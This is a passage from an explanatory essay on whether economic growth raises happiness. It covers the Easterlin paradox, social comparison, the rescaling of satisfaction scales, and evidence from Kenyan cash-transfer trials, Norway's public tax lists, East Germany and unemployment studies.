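O'Connor answered that the new figures were within the range he had already reported and came from the shorter of the two data sets. He also objected to thinking in terms of doublings. An extra percentage point of annual growth takes about 70 years to double a country's income, which is longer than many people live, and he thinks a gain spread over so long can't be compared with a sudden one. The Founders Pledge analyst replied that a poor country could grow much faster than that. If it caught up as some East Asian countries have, it might rise from about 4 to about 6 on the ladder.

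O'Connor's objection about time would also matter less if AI made economies grow much faster. Drexler's thousandfold increase in resources is about ten doublings, which would add 0.7 points at the lowest of these estimates and 3 points at 0.3 per doubling. But no country in the values surveys became even ten times as rich during the period they cover, so these figures are little more than guesses.

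### Does growth help poor countries more?

Many people expect growth to raise happiness only until a country is comfortably off. Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard found some support for this in a 2024 paper using Gallup data from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019, which they summarise in the Economics Observatory's *Does getting richer make people happier?* Happiness rose with income in low- and middle-income countries, but in high-income countries growth in income and growth in happiness were not significantly correlated, as the paradox predicts.

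The three economists acknowledge that this period is short for studying long-run trends. It also begins during the global recession, so in many countries it mainly covers a recovery. O'Connor adds that such analyses usually pick up year-to-year changes. When he and Easterlin compared trends, the slope was smaller for 71 less-developed countries than for developed ones, and neither slope was significant.

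He also points to individual countries. Nigeria's income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, but its people became less satisfied. Happiness also stayed flat or fell during rapid growth in Japan (1958–1987), China (1990–2018) and India (2006–2018). These cases show that growth can fail to raise happiness even in a poor country, though it may still help sometimes. Nigeria is one of the five countries whose samples Stevenson and Wolfers considered unrepresentative.

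Oparina and her co-authors found that, among high-income countries, richer ones were no happier than less rich ones after accounting for health and social support. But growth can pay for better health, so this result may leave out some of growth's benefits.

### What else could keep happiness from rising

If growth does little for happiness, social comparison is one possible explanation. Another is that the gains go mostly to the rich. O'Connor cites a study of 46 countries by Mikucka, Sarracino and Dubrow, who found that life satisfaction was more likely to rise with growth where inequality was stable or falling and where people continued to trust one another.

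Inequality can also make the effect of comparison worse. Suppose average income rises by 50% but a typical worker's rises by only 20%. With k and s at 0.5, the worker becomes slightly less satisfied, by 0.01 points, because average income rose more than his own. If everyone's income had risen by 20%, he would have gained about 0.05 points. So if growth is unequal enough, the trend can be flat even when s is well below 1.

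Another explanation is that unhappiness can cause growth, which Bartolini, Sarracino and colleagues call defensive growth. As people trust their neighbours less or find the local park too polluted, they spend more on private substitutes, such as a burglar alarm or a holiday somewhere cleaner. They have to work more to pay for these, so the economy grows, which may further damage trust and the environment. O'Connor describes some recent supporting evidence, including a finding that growth reduces trust in countries with high inequality.

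Easterlin explained long-run changes in national happiness mainly by jobs and the safety net. Happiness in China fell in the 1990s as both deteriorated, and it recovered after the government improved them. Happiness in Japan began to rise only after growth had slowed, which Sarracino and colleagues attribute to an expansion of the safety net. In ten European countries, Easterlin and O'Connor found that the generosity of the safety net best predicted long-run changes in life satisfaction.

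Founders Pledge also compared trends across countries to test several alternatives to growth, including health, pollution and safety nets. Countries where health improved more did not become noticeably happier, and countries where pollution worsened or safety nets weakened tended to become slightly happier. The safety-net data were poor and covered only about 30 countries, most of them not rich. Pollution is unlikely to make people happier, so comparing trends across countries is probably not a reliable way to find out what causes happiness.

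Some critics suggest that trends are flat simply because happiness scores cannot rise above 10, while income has no limit. But in 2020 even the happiest countries averaged below 8, and more than 50 countries were below the middle of the scale, so most had plenty of room to improve.

### What a flat trend can show about comparison

If comparison were the only thing that reduced the benefit of shared growth, we could estimate s from these trends. Within a country, doubling a household's income goes with a rise of about 0.3 points, according to the Economics Observatory article. If doubling everyone's income adds 0.17 points, as in the preferred Gallup analysis, about two-fifths of the individual gain is lost, so s is about 0.4. The values surveys' figure of 0.07 points would make s nearly 0.8, and the Founders Pledge figure of 0.3 would make it zero.

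This range covers all six of the earlier estimates of s, so we cannot use the trends to tell which is right. The margins of error are also too wide to favour an s of 1 over an s of 0.5. Founders Pledge had argued that the effects of growth were about as large as those of cash transfers to individuals. Plant made the related objection that people who received the cash also moved ahead of others, like a worker who alone gets a raise.

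Even a precisely measured trend in national happiness would not show how much comparison reduces the benefits of growth. A flat trend could instead result from declining trust or a weaker safety net, which could cancel those benefits even for people who never think about their neighbours' incomes. Happiness could also rise despite the effects of comparison if better social policies more than made up for them. And because these trends come from survey answers, a flat one could mean that people feel better than their parents did but rate their lives more strictly.

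## Whether people feel no better or grade their lives more strictly

Satisfaction scores could stay flat even if economic growth has made people more satisfied, because people may now demand more of a life before they rate it a 7. In the same way, the average mark in a class stays the same when pupils improve every year and their teacher becomes stricter at the same rate.

How people use such scales seems to depend on what they think is possible. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) describe an experiment in which people matched ages with labels from "young" to "old". The participants divided the life expectancy of the time into five 15-year stretches. If people lived longer, the label for a 60-year-old might change from "somewhat old" to "middle-aged". The top of the Cantril ladder stands for the best possible life, which may also improve as a country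 gets richer.

### Two equations for the same scores

Prati and Senik write the two explanations as equations. In both, c is a person's circumstances, such as income, and c̄ is the standard the person judges them by. The function h turns circumstances into a feeling of satisfaction, and f turns that feeling into a number on the scale.

Rising standards cancel the feeling: score = f(h(c, c̄))

Rising standards make the grading stricter: score = f(h(c), c̄)

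In the first equation, the feeling depends partly on the standard. If a worker's income and standard rise together, he feels no more satisfied and gives the same number as before. Economists call this the hedonic treadmill. In the second equation, which describes rescaling, the feeling depends only on the worker's circumstances, so he does feel better. His standard affects only which number he chooses, and because it has risen with his income, he gives the same number as before.

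Current scores cannot show whether people feel no better or grade their lives more strictly. If the town's workers answer 7 before their raise and 7 a few years later, either equation can produce both answers. Prati and Senik mention a study of a migration lottery in New Zealand that ran into this difficulty. Successful applicants had much higher incomes and rated their position above the one they had held before moving, but they reported no higher wellbeing than unsuccessful applicants. The researchers attributed this to rescaling. But the migrants may also have had richer people to compare themselves with and really felt no better.

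Comparison can work through either equation. A neighbour's new kitchen may make a worker less satisfied with his life. Or he may only learn from it that life can be better than he had imagined, and so rate his own life a 6 instead of a 7 without any envy. If the second effect is common, the values of s estimated from satisfaction surveys partly measure how people grade their lives, and they overstate how much comparison reduces satisfaction.

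### Correcting scores with memories

Prati and Senik use people's ratings of how satisfied they were in the past. Someone who says today how satisfied they were five years ago presumably answers on today's scale. If they remember the feeling correctly, any difference between that answer and the one they gave at the time shows how their scale has changed.

The scale can stretch, because the best possible life has improved while the worst has not, or shift, because both have improved equally:

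reported score = (underlying satisfaction − shift) ÷ stretch

At the start the shift is 0 and the stretch is 1, so someone with an underlying satisfaction of 8 reports 8. Their report can then fall even if they feel no worse. If the scale stretches by a tenth, they report 8 ÷ 1.1, or about 7.3. If it shifts up by two points instead, they report 8 − 2 = 6.

Prati and Senik have too little information to estimate the shift and the stretch reliably together, so they calculate one version that assumes only a stretch and another that assumes only a shift. They also have to allow for faulty memory. In January 2024 they asked roughly 1,600 Americans where they stood on the ladder, and two weeks later asked them where they had stood two weeks before. People's scales should hardly change in two weeks, but the recalled scores were on average 0.12 points lower than the original ones. Prati and Senik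 treat this difference as the normal memory bias and remove it from every comparison.

The first step for the United States shows how the correction works. In 1959–63, Americans put themselves at 6.59 on average. In 1964–68 they put themselves at 6.81, but said they had stood at only 5.92 five years earlier. The recalled score is 0.67 below the original one, and memory bias accounts for 0.12 of that. If the scale shifted, it moved up by the remaining 0.55, so 6.81 on the new scale equals 7.36 on the old one. If the scale stretched, it stretched by a factor of 6.59 ÷ (5.92 + 0.12), or 1.09, so 6.81 equals 7.43 on the old scale. Prati and Senik repeat this for each five-year period, adding up the shifts or multiplying the stretches.

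### Half a century of American scores

The data begin with Cantril's interviews in 1959 and end with Gallup's in 2008. In every survey, Americans on average said their lives had improved over the previous five years, typically by about three-quarters of a point. Yet the scores they gave their current lives hardly rose from survey to survey.

| | 1959–63 | 2004–08 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported score | 6.59 | 7.11 | 1.1 |
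| Corrected score if the scale shifted | 6.59 | 12.68 | 1.9 |
| Corrected score if the scale stretched | 6.59 | 17.21 | 2.6 |
| Real GDP per person | $18,562 | $50,770 | 2.7 |

Prati and Senik describe the corrected increases as about double for the shift and about 2.5 times for the stretch, while GDP per person almost tripled. With either correction, the Easterlin paradox disappears for the United States.

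The corrected scores are hard to take literally. Both are above 10, which would mean that the average American in 2008 was more satisfied than anyone in 1959 living the best life they could imagine. The shift version also puts the worst possible life of 2008 at 5.6 on the 1959 ladder, only one point below the average American life in 1959. And we can say that satisfaction doubled only if we assume that the bottom of the 1959 ladder meant no satisfaction at all.

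The gains are also far larger than income alone would predict. At any one time, households with twice the income score about 0.3 points higher. American GDP per person doubled almost one and a half times, which would predict a rise of less than half a point on the 1959 ladder, or about one point if each step had since become 2.4 times as large. The corrected scores rose by 6 and 11 points. Longer lives, more schooling and a more democratic country may explain some of the rest, but probably not most of it.

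Prati and Senik expect the true rise in American happiness to lie between what the reported scores show and the more than doubling shown by the corrected scores. The reported scores are right only if there was no rescaling, and the corrected scores only if there was no treadmill. Prati and Senik consider both assumptions too extreme, but they do not estimate how much each process contributed.

### A pandemic and a war

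The correction does not always make the trend look better. Prati and Senik also applied it to two kinds of disaster that had surprisingly little effect on satisfaction scores.

| Country and years | Change in reported score | Change after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | +0.08 | −0.59 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | +0.12 | −0.11 |
| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | +0.01 | −1.40 (scale shrank) or −2.00 (scale shifted down) |

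In 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, Germans reported an average satisfaction of 7.69, slightly higher than in any of the previous three years. When members of the same panel looked back in 2022, they rated 2020 at 6.58, well below the years before it. Prati and Senik think that people expected less of life during the pandemic, so they rated their lives higher even though they enjoyed them less.

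Evidence from outside these surveys supports the idea that well-being fell in 2020 without satisfaction ratings showing it. In three-quarters of the countries in the World Happiness Report's data, satisfaction in 2020 was at least as high as in 2017–2019, while major depression and anxiety disorders became about 25% more common worldwide. But Germans looking back in 2022 knew that 2020 had been the year of lockdowns, so some may have worked out how they must have felt instead of remembering it.

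The French survey avoids this problem because it asked people every year about the year before. In 2020, French respondents rated 2019 at 6.72, although people had reported only 6.60 at the time. After the correction, satisfaction fell in 2020, but by much less than in Germany. It then rose by about half a point in 2021, to well above its level in 2019. It seems unlikely that the French were more satisfied in the second year of the pandemic than before it began, so the correction may have been wrong there.

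The most dramatic case is Ukraine, where the average ladder score was 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after the Russian invasion. But in 2023 people recalled standing at 6.56 five years earlier. The war probably made people feel worse even though the scores stayed flat. The size of the corrected fall is much less certain, because people at war may remember peace as better than it was. Millions of Ukrainians had also left the country by 2023, so the two surveys sampled different populations.

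### How far to trust the memories

The American result depends heavily on the memory bias of 0.12. Prati and Senik measured this bias over two weeks in 2024 but apply it to memories of five years earlier, going back to the 1960s. Nine of these five-year comparisons link the first period to the last, so any error in the bias is multiplied by nine. In the shift version, each additional 0.1 points of bias lowers the final score by 0.9 points. With a bias of 0.6, the largest that Prati and Senik tried, the final score falls from 12.7 to about 8.4, which is still a clear rise from the first period. With a bias of about 0.74, the correction disappears.

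Prati and Senik tested whether memory bias grows with time by asking 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes. The average error was about the same for incomes from one year earlier as for incomes from two years earlier. But an income is a definite figure that people can look up or work out, and the test did not compare two weeks with five years.

The bias may grow over longer periods if, as Easterlin thought, people judge their past incomes by today's aspirations. Incomes hardly change in two weeks, so a two-week test would miss almost all of this error, but over five years of growth it could be large. People would then recall being less satisfied than they were, even if nobody had changed how they used the scale. The recalled scores therefore cannot show which explanation is right. If people remember their feelings and not just their circumstances, the scores show how satisfaction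 changed.

Other evidence also suggests that such memories are unreliable. Prati analysed 12 years of a British survey that asked over 27,000 people whether they were more or less satisfied than a year before. Their answers often contradicted the satisfaction scores they had given each year. Features of the scale could not fully explain the contradictions, and biased recall was partly responsible.

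An error in one survey also carries forward to 2008. A single poll from 1998 represents all of 1994–98. Prati and Senik list its average current score as 7.10 and its average recalled score as 5.70, but the difference between them as 0.40. If the difference is right and one of the averages is wrong, the final score in the shift version is a full point too high. The series stops at the start of the financial crisis, so it cannot show whether Americans' satisfaction has risen or fallen since.

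Still, recalled scores seem to contain real information. In a British panel of 990 people, Prati and Senik compared changes in satisfaction with whether people said they felt better or worse than a year before. The correlation was 0.34 for reported scores and between 0.53 and 0.60 for corrected ones. This is a weak test, because people gave the direct statements and the recalled scores in the same interview and could have made the same mistake in both. In a harder test, using German data from the 1980s, corrected changes in satisfaction were better than reported changes at predicting who would marry or have a child the following year.

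### Other evidence on how people use the scale

Prati and Senik also asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years. It had risen for 42%, stayed the same for 38% and fallen for 20%. Only 9% thought both the best and the worst possible life had improved, as the shift version requires, and 15% thought only the best had, as in the stretch version. Many people therefore notice their standards changing, but no single pattern describes most of them.

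Studies of individuals suggest that people do change how strictly they grade their lives, but only modestly. Kaiser, in *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports* (2022), used British panel data and people's memories to correct for this. He found that events that make people less satisfied usually also make them grade more leniently, and events that make them more satisfied usually make them grade more strictly, so uncorrected scores understate the change. The effects on grading were particularly strong for unemployment and widowhood. The correction rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, or whether it was statistically significant. This is reassuring for research on individual events, but uncorrected scores can still get the size of an effect wrong, and small changes in grading could add up over fifty years.

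Researchers can also study scale use without relying on memory. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked about 3,350 online workers questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle is on a scale from 0 to 100. Some people gave higher numbers than others throughout, and some used more of the scale. These habits also showed up in their answers about wellbeing. About half of the variation between people in how high their numbers were, and nearly 90% of the variation in how much of the scale they used, persisted over about seven weeks.

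Benjamin and colleagues warn that changes in how people use rating scales could look like hedonic adaptation. Their questions ask people to rate things such as the darkness of a circle, and repeating them over decades would show whether people had become stricter about everything. But economic growth could make people stricter about what counts as a good life without changing how they rate circles, and the questions would not detect that.

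Some researchers are less worried about differences in scale use. A paper from the Happier Lives Institute on *the comparability of subjective scales* proposes that people want others to understand them, so they interpret a scale as they expect others will. That would help make different people's answers comparable at any one time. It would do less to prevent rescaling after a society-wide change, because everyone's idea of what a 7 means could shift together.

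O'Connor, citing Prati and Senik, discusses the idea that national happiness is bound to stagnate because people judge it subjectively, and answers that many countries have seen lasting rises or falls in their scores. Standards therefore do not simply keep pace with conditions everywhere, whether they affect how people feel or how strictly they grade their lives.

### Predicting answers and predicting feelings

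Whichever explanation is right, values of s estimated from past scores are a reasonable guide to how people will answer a survey after a society-wide change, because those scores already reflect both processes. Judging by the Ukrainian figures, the average may barely move even when people's lives have changed drastically.

Predicting feelings is harder, because a smaller rise in scores can reflect either less satisfaction or stricter grading. With k and s at 0.5, the town's shared raise adds 0.10 points to each worker's score, while a lone worker's raise adds 0.20. If the 0.10 difference is all satisfaction lost to comparison, each worker in the town feels only 0.10 points better. If it is all stricter grading, each feels 0.20 points better, and if it is half of each, 0.15. Even 0.20 may be too low, since Kaiser's results suggest that a lone worker who gets a raise also grades more strictly.

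Rescaling also complicates the evidence that people forecast their satisfaction badly. East Germans forecast 7.31 for 1996 using their 1991 scale, before they had spent five years learning how West Germans lived. If their scale had stretched by about 15% by 1996, a satisfaction of 7.31 on the old scale would have become the 6.38 they reported, and they would have predicted their feelings correctly. But rescaling cannot fully explain forecasting errors. Prati and Senik report that Odermatt and Stutzer checked for rescaling in part of their German data and concluded that it could not fully account for how satisfaction changed after major life events.

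A reviewer who cares about feelings should therefore ask for more than a forecast of satisfaction scores. Answers about whether people were in pain or laughed yesterday depend less on how strictly they grade their lives. If a plan improved those answers but left satisfaction scores flat, the scores would be poor evidence that the plan had failed.

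## What happened when whole communities changed at once

Most estimates of s come from people whose incomes differ for ordinary reasons, such as having a better job. To predict how the town would react, it helps to look at places where many people's incomes changed at about the same time, or where many people suddenly learned what others earned. In nearly all these places some people gained more than others, so the results also show how people react when they gain less than those around them.

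### Cash for half of the poor households

Between 2011 and 2013, the charity GiveDirectly gave money to 503 poor households in 60 villages in western Kenya. It used thatched roofs as a sign of poverty and chose among the households that had them by lottery. Another 505 thatched-roof households in the same villages lost the lottery. Adjusted for local prices, winners received either $404 or $1,525, while losers typically spent about $158 a month.

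At the end of the trial, winners were more satisfied with their lives than losers by 0.17 standard deviations. This could be because the winners felt better or because the losers felt worse. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas found no harm to the losers' psychological wellbeing on average. But in *Your Gain Is My Pain* (2015), Haushofer, Reisinger and Shapiro analysed the same trial differently. A lottery had also decided who got the larger payments, so some villages received more money than others by chance. The more money other people in their village received, the less satisfied the losers were with their own lives.

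Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, found this believable in Development Impact's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, because chance had created the differences between villages. He noted that the estimated harm to losers was larger than the benefit to winners, but in a 2019 revision of the paper, the harm was only about half as large as the benefit. Even then, a village as a whole could have ended up less satisfied, since only about 9% of its households got money. Whether it did depends on how villagers with metal roofs felt, and the survey did not include them.

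Losers did not become significantly less happy, more stressed or more depressed, which supports the idea that s is larger for life evaluation than for momentary feeling. But the happiness question asked how happy people were "taking all things together", which calls for an overall judgement, much as the satisfaction question does. If comparison affects such judgements, happiness should have fallen too.

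A trial in Malawi, which Özler worked on, fits this idea even less well. Researchers offered cash to some adolescent girls in an area but not to others. Girls who weren't offered it showed more anxiety and depression, enough to cancel the recipients' gains across the area. But recipients' siblings felt better, perhaps because the money helped the whole household.

The harm soon faded in both countries. The economist Sally Murray reports that the Kenyan losers' life satisfaction had recovered after 15 months. They may have got used to their neighbours' good fortune, or the winners may have spent most of the money, leaving less to envy.

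Özler suspects that choosing people at random caused some of the harm. He imagines a university that promotes one of two equally good lecturers and gives the other no explanation. The second lecturer will wonder what he did wrong, but he might accept the decision if he had narrowly missed a published points threshold. The Kenyans who were not chosen had no such threshold, and according to Murray, staff told them they would not get a payment later either.

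### Cash for every poor household

GiveDirectly's next trial in the area was much larger. Between 2014 and early 2017, it gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 households. A lottery divided 653 villages into two nearly equal groups (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*). In one group, every household with a thatched roof, about a third of all households, got the money, and in the other group nobody did. Equally poor neighbors in the same village were therefore treated alike.

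At the height of the programme, the money was equivalent to about 17% of a year's economic output in the paid villages. Recipients spent most of it locally, so shops and grain mills earned more and wages rose. A year and a half after the payments began, the households that had received nothing, who were the majority, were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have, about the same increase as among recipients. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

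Egger and four co-authors found that recipients' psychological wellbeing improved, while non-recipients' did not change significantly. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers in Kenya* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2018), had found more favourable results for non-recipients. The table gives its results in standard deviations.

| Measure | Recipients | Better-off neighbours in paid villages |
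|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing index | +0.09 | +0.11 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.15 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Happiness | +0.01 (not significant) | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.10 |

The two analyses compared different people. The 2018 analysis compared better-off households in paid villages with those in unpaid ones. The later analysis covers everyone who got no money, including poor households in unpaid villages. It also accounts for payments in nearby villages, which matters because a typical household lives within two kilometres of seven other villages. Nesterak wrote in *What Happens to People and Businesses When Cash Transfers Scale?* that everyone seemed better off, which is true of spending but slightly overstates the later wellbeing results.

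The neighbours' results in the table could mean that comparison cancelled part of the gain in life satisfaction from higher wages and did not affect happiness or stress. But the difference between 0.04 and 0.10 is small enough to be due to chance.

Several things could explain why the larger trial did not repeat the harm found in the smaller one. The neighbours' own incomes rose, which may have made up for any envy. They also had little reason to feel overtaken. In unpaid villages, a better-off household owned about $1,370 worth of movable possessions and a poor one about $680, and the payments added only about $180 to a recipient's possessions, although recipients did catch up in yearly spending. Interviewers in the larger trial typically came ten months after the last payment, compared with about four months in the smaller one, so they could have missed resentment that had already faded.

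Poor households in unpaid villages had also lost a lottery, though one between villages, so they provide a useful check. Their life satisfaction was almost the same whether a third or two-thirds of the villages in their area had been paid. It was 0.02 standard deviations higher in the areas with more payments, with a margin of error of about 0.08. Perhaps people mind good luck in the next village less than good luck next door, which would fit Clark and Senik's survey of reference groups.

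Egger and colleagues mention one possible harm from comparison. Better-off neighbours gained so much from the extra business that wealth inequality rose slightly in some villages, which could matter to people who care about their relative standing.

### A basic income for whole villages

Neither trial paid everyone. In GiveDirectly's basic income trial, every adult in a chosen village receives money, which is closer to the town's shared raise. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic* reports that the trial covers 14,474 households in 295 Kenyan villages. Some villages get payments for 12 years, some got them for two years, some got a lump sum, and others get nothing. GiveDirectly's *Comparing universal basic income (UBI) to a single lump sum* values each kind of payment at the equivalent of $0.75 a day.

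During the pandemic, people in the paid villages reported modestly less hunger, illness and depression than people in the unpaid ones. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues later found in *Universal Basic Income* (2023) that villages with the 12-year payments had more businesses and higher revenues. People there worked about as much as before, but more of them worked for themselves. Tavneet Suri, one of the researchers, told the news site Vox that people paid monthly generally had better mental health than those paid a lump sum. She speculated that having to invest a large sum might be stressful.

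Recipients were less depressed even though everyone around them got the same payment, which is evidence against an s of 1, at least for feelings. However, the trial cannot be used to estimate s, because nobody received the basic income alone. Recipients may also have compared themselves with people in villages that received no payments, in which case they got ahead of part of their reference group.

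Recipients might also have given answers they thought would please the charity. One of two outside evaluators quoted in *Early findings from the world's largest UBI study* raised bias in such self-reports as a problem and asked for a more careful explanation of how the payments improved wellbeing.

### When Norwegians could look up each other's incomes

In Norway, people's knowledge of each other's incomes changed while the incomes themselves stayed the same. Norwegian tax records had been public since the nineteenth century, but to read them people had to visit a tax office or town hall during three weeks of the year and search through a book. In the autumn of 2001 newspapers put the records online, where people could look up anyone's income anonymously.

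Perez-Truglia shows that Norwegians mainly used the lists to look up people they knew. In a 2007 survey, about 40% of taxpayers said they had used the online lists. Of those users, 61% had searched for close relatives, 42% for friends and 6% for politicians. One app ranked a user's Facebook friends by income. In 2014, the government let people see who had searched for them, and the number of searches fell by 88%.

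Perez-Truglia analysed 48,570 answers to a Norwegian survey from 1985 to 2013 to find out how the lists affected wellbeing. Before 2001, the richest household was happier than the poorest by 0.31 standard deviations. Afterwards the gap was 29% larger, at 0.40. The gap in life satisfaction grew by 21%, from 0.59 to 0.71, but this evidence is weaker because the survey had asked about life satisfaction only once before the lists went online.

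Something else in 2001 could have widened the gap, such as the collapse of internet companies' share prices. Perez-Truglia tested this in two ways. First, he used people's age, education and household to predict who had internet access at home. The happiness gap grew by 56% among people more likely to have it and did not change among the rest. Second, he repeated the analysis in Germany, which had no such lists. The gap in life satisfaction hardly changed there, either overall or among people likely to be online. These results make it unlikely that a European downturn or the spread of the internet itself widened the gap.

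Average happiness in Norway did not change significantly. The lists therefore seem to have made richer people happier and poorer people less happy, as they would if people care about rank.

Perez-Truglia's lower bound for s comes from the growth in the happiness gap. If people before 2001 enjoyed their incomes only for what they could buy, and the whole 29% increase came from comparison, then comparison accounts for 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or 22%, of the later gap. If comparison already accounted for half of the gap before 2001, its share of the later gap is (0.5 + 0.29) ÷ 1.29, or 61%. Given the margin of error in the 29% estimate, the lower bound could be anywhere from about 8% to 33%.

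The 22% lower bound also depends on how the lists affected people. The link between people's actual income rank and the rank they thought they had grew by only 8.5%, so people learning their true rank probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Newspapers reported that children from poorer families were bullied. If the bullies care about rank, a raise for everyone would not stop the bullying, so it belongs in s even though it is not envy. The lists may also have made people think about money more often, and so care more about what their own income could buy. That part of the increase would not come from comparison, and counting it as comparison would make 22% too high to be a true lower bound.

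### Changing neighbours after communism

East Germans experienced both kinds of change after 1990, because their incomes rose and they could suddenly see much more of how West Germans lived. In the German panel survey, their average life satisfaction fell from about 6.6 in mid-1990 to about 6.0 in 1991, as factories closed, and then partly recovered. In *Money Does Matter!* (2004), Frijters, Haisken-DeNew and Shields estimated that real household incomes in the east rose by over 40% in the decade after 1991, and attributed 35% to 40% of the rise in satisfaction over that decade to the extra income.

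A change of reference group could have cancelled a gain of this size. Suppose an East German's income rises by 40%, along with everyone else's in the east. If she keeps comparing herself with other East Germans, her satisfaction rises by 0.08 points, with k and s again at 0.5. If she starts comparing herself with West Germans who earn 50% more than she now does, she ends up 0.02 points less satisfied than before her income rose. Satisfaction in the east rose after 1991, so either most people did not switch completely or other improvements outweighed the effect.

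Many East Germans may have started comparing themselves with the West long before reunification, because most could watch West German television. The area around Dresden had almost no reception, so researchers could compare its residents with other East Germans. In *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations* (2013), Hyll and Schneider found that people who watched more television wanted a higher standard of living. But in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), Kern and Hainmueller found that East Germans who could receive the western channels were more satisfied with life in East Germany, despite seeing richer people on screen, probably because they enjoyed the entertainment.

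Elsewhere in Eastern Europe, life satisfaction fell and rose with the economy in the 1990s but recovered less fully, as Easterlin found in *Lost in Transition* (2009). People became more satisfied with their material living standards and less satisfied with their work, health and family lives. Comparison with Western Europe might explain part of the shortfall, but it should have reduced satisfaction with living standards first, and that improved. *Happiness Convergence in Transition Countries* (Guriev and Melnikov, 2018) found that by 2016 people in formerly communist countries were no longer less satisfied than people in comparable countries.

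### Hope in a traffic jam

The economist Albert Hirschman expected that people would sometimes welcome the success of others, because they would take it as a sign of their own. In *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (1973), with a mathematical appendix by Michael Rothschild, he describes a driver stuck in a tunnel with two lanes going the same way. When the other lane starts to move, the driver is pleased, because his own lane will probably move soon. If his lane stays blocked, he begins to suspect that someone is cheating and may cross into the other lane illegally. Hirschman called the initial pleasure the tunnel effect, and warned that governments could mistake it for lasting tolerance of inequality. He also thought the effect would be weak in societies divided by ethnicity or religion, where people would not expect another group's progress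 to reach them.

The comparison formula can also include this hope. Suppose that everyone in town except one worker gets the 50% raise, and that he thinks he has a probability p of getting it soon. Comparison lowers his satisfaction by k × s times the log rise. If he enjoys an expected raise in advance as much as a real one, hope increases his satisfaction by k × p times the log rise. He is then more satisfied than before if p is greater than s. With k and s at 0.5 and p at 0.8, he gains 0.06 points while he waits, but ends up 0.10 points below where he started once he learns that no raise is coming. The formula leaves out any anger at being cheated, so his disappointment could be worse.

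Russia in the 1990s was a good place to look for such hope, because incomes were changing quickly and few people could tell what they would earn in a year or two. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik used a survey that followed Russians from 1994 to 2000. She estimated each person's reference income, the typical income of people with similar characteristics, such as education and occupation. People were more satisfied when their reference income was higher, the opposite of what the comparison formula predicts. Senik concluded that Russians treated the incomes of similar people as information about their own prospects.

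In a later paper, *Ambition and Jealousy* (2008), she found the same pattern in other formerly communist countries and in the United States, while in Western Europe a higher reference income made people less satisfied. This fits Hirschman's argument if people in the first group of countries had more reason to expect their incomes to change. But a Russian engineer who earned less than other engineers may have been fairly satisfied because he knew his training had given him valuable skills, which made him hopeful even if he never thought about his colleagues' pay.

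Poland provides evidence of the later resentment. Grosfeld and Senik (2010), in *The Emerging Aversion to Inequality*, analysed regular opinion polls from 1992 to 2005. In the early years, Poles did not seem to mind growing inequality and may have seen it as a sign of opportunity. From about 1997, greater inequality was associated with lower satisfaction, although the economy was growing quickly. Trust in politicians fell at about the same time, as one would expect if people thought others were getting ahead unfairly. But something else, such as a series of political scandals, could have caused both changes, and one country's history is not enough to show which explanation is right.

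### Losing a job when many others do

Unemployment appears to be easier to bear when others are unemployed too. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), Andrew Clark used a British survey from the 1990s that interviewed the same people every year. Unemployed people had worse mental wellbeing than people with jobs, but the gap was smaller in regions with high unemployment and for people whose partners or other household members were out of work. The pattern was strongest among men. Clark argues that being out of work breaks a social norm, which feels less shameful when many others break it too.

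*The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2004) measured the norm more directly, using the results of a Swiss referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Unemployed people were less satisfied in places where more of their neighbours had voted for the cut. This supports the idea that other people's disapproval hurts, but not necessarily the idea that the disapproval fades as unemployment rises.

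The gap in wellbeing between people with and without jobs can also shrink because those with jobs become more anxious. In *Boon or Bane?* (2010), Clark, Knabe and Rätzel found in German data that high regional unemployment lowered the wellbeing of employed people and had much less effect on the unemployed. Among men, the effect depended more on their job prospects than on whether they had a job. Men with good prospects felt worse when unemployment was high, whereas those with poor prospects were less badly affected or even felt better.

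Other researchers found that losing a job hurt no less when many others were also out of work. Oesch and Lipps (2013), in *Does Unemployment Hurt Less if There Is More of It Around?*, followed people in Germany from 1984 to 2010 and in Switzerland from 2000 to 2010. Losing a job reduced life satisfaction just as much where regional unemployment was high as where it was low. In Odermatt and Stutzer's German data, losing a job along with a plant's whole workforce hurt at least as much in the first year as becoming unemployed in other ways.

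Clark measured mental strain in Britain, while Oesch and Lipps measured life satisfaction in two other countries, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, it would be unwise to assume that losing a job hurts much less when many other people are out of work too. High unemployment makes it harder to find a new job, and that alone could cancel any relief from feeling less ashamed.

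### Who misses out, what they see and what they expect

Missing out seems to hurt most when people see no good reason why others gained and they did not. The losers of the first Kenyan lottery were as poor as the winners, and the Malawian girls who missed out had qualified for the same programme as the recipients. The better-off neighbours in the larger Kenyan trial could at least see that the money was going to people in poorer houses. If people in a small group have no idea why they were left out, a plan may therefore harm each of them more than a plan that leaves out a large group would harm each of its members.

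Norway is the only one of these cases in which visibility changed and incomes did not, so it is the best evidence that visibility matters by itself. It also suggests that it matters who becomes visible. Norwegians had always known that shipowners were rich, but they learned from the lists what their cousins earned. A new metal roof in a Kenyan village is just as easy to notice, which may be one reason the money affected neighbours there but apparently not poor households in other villages.

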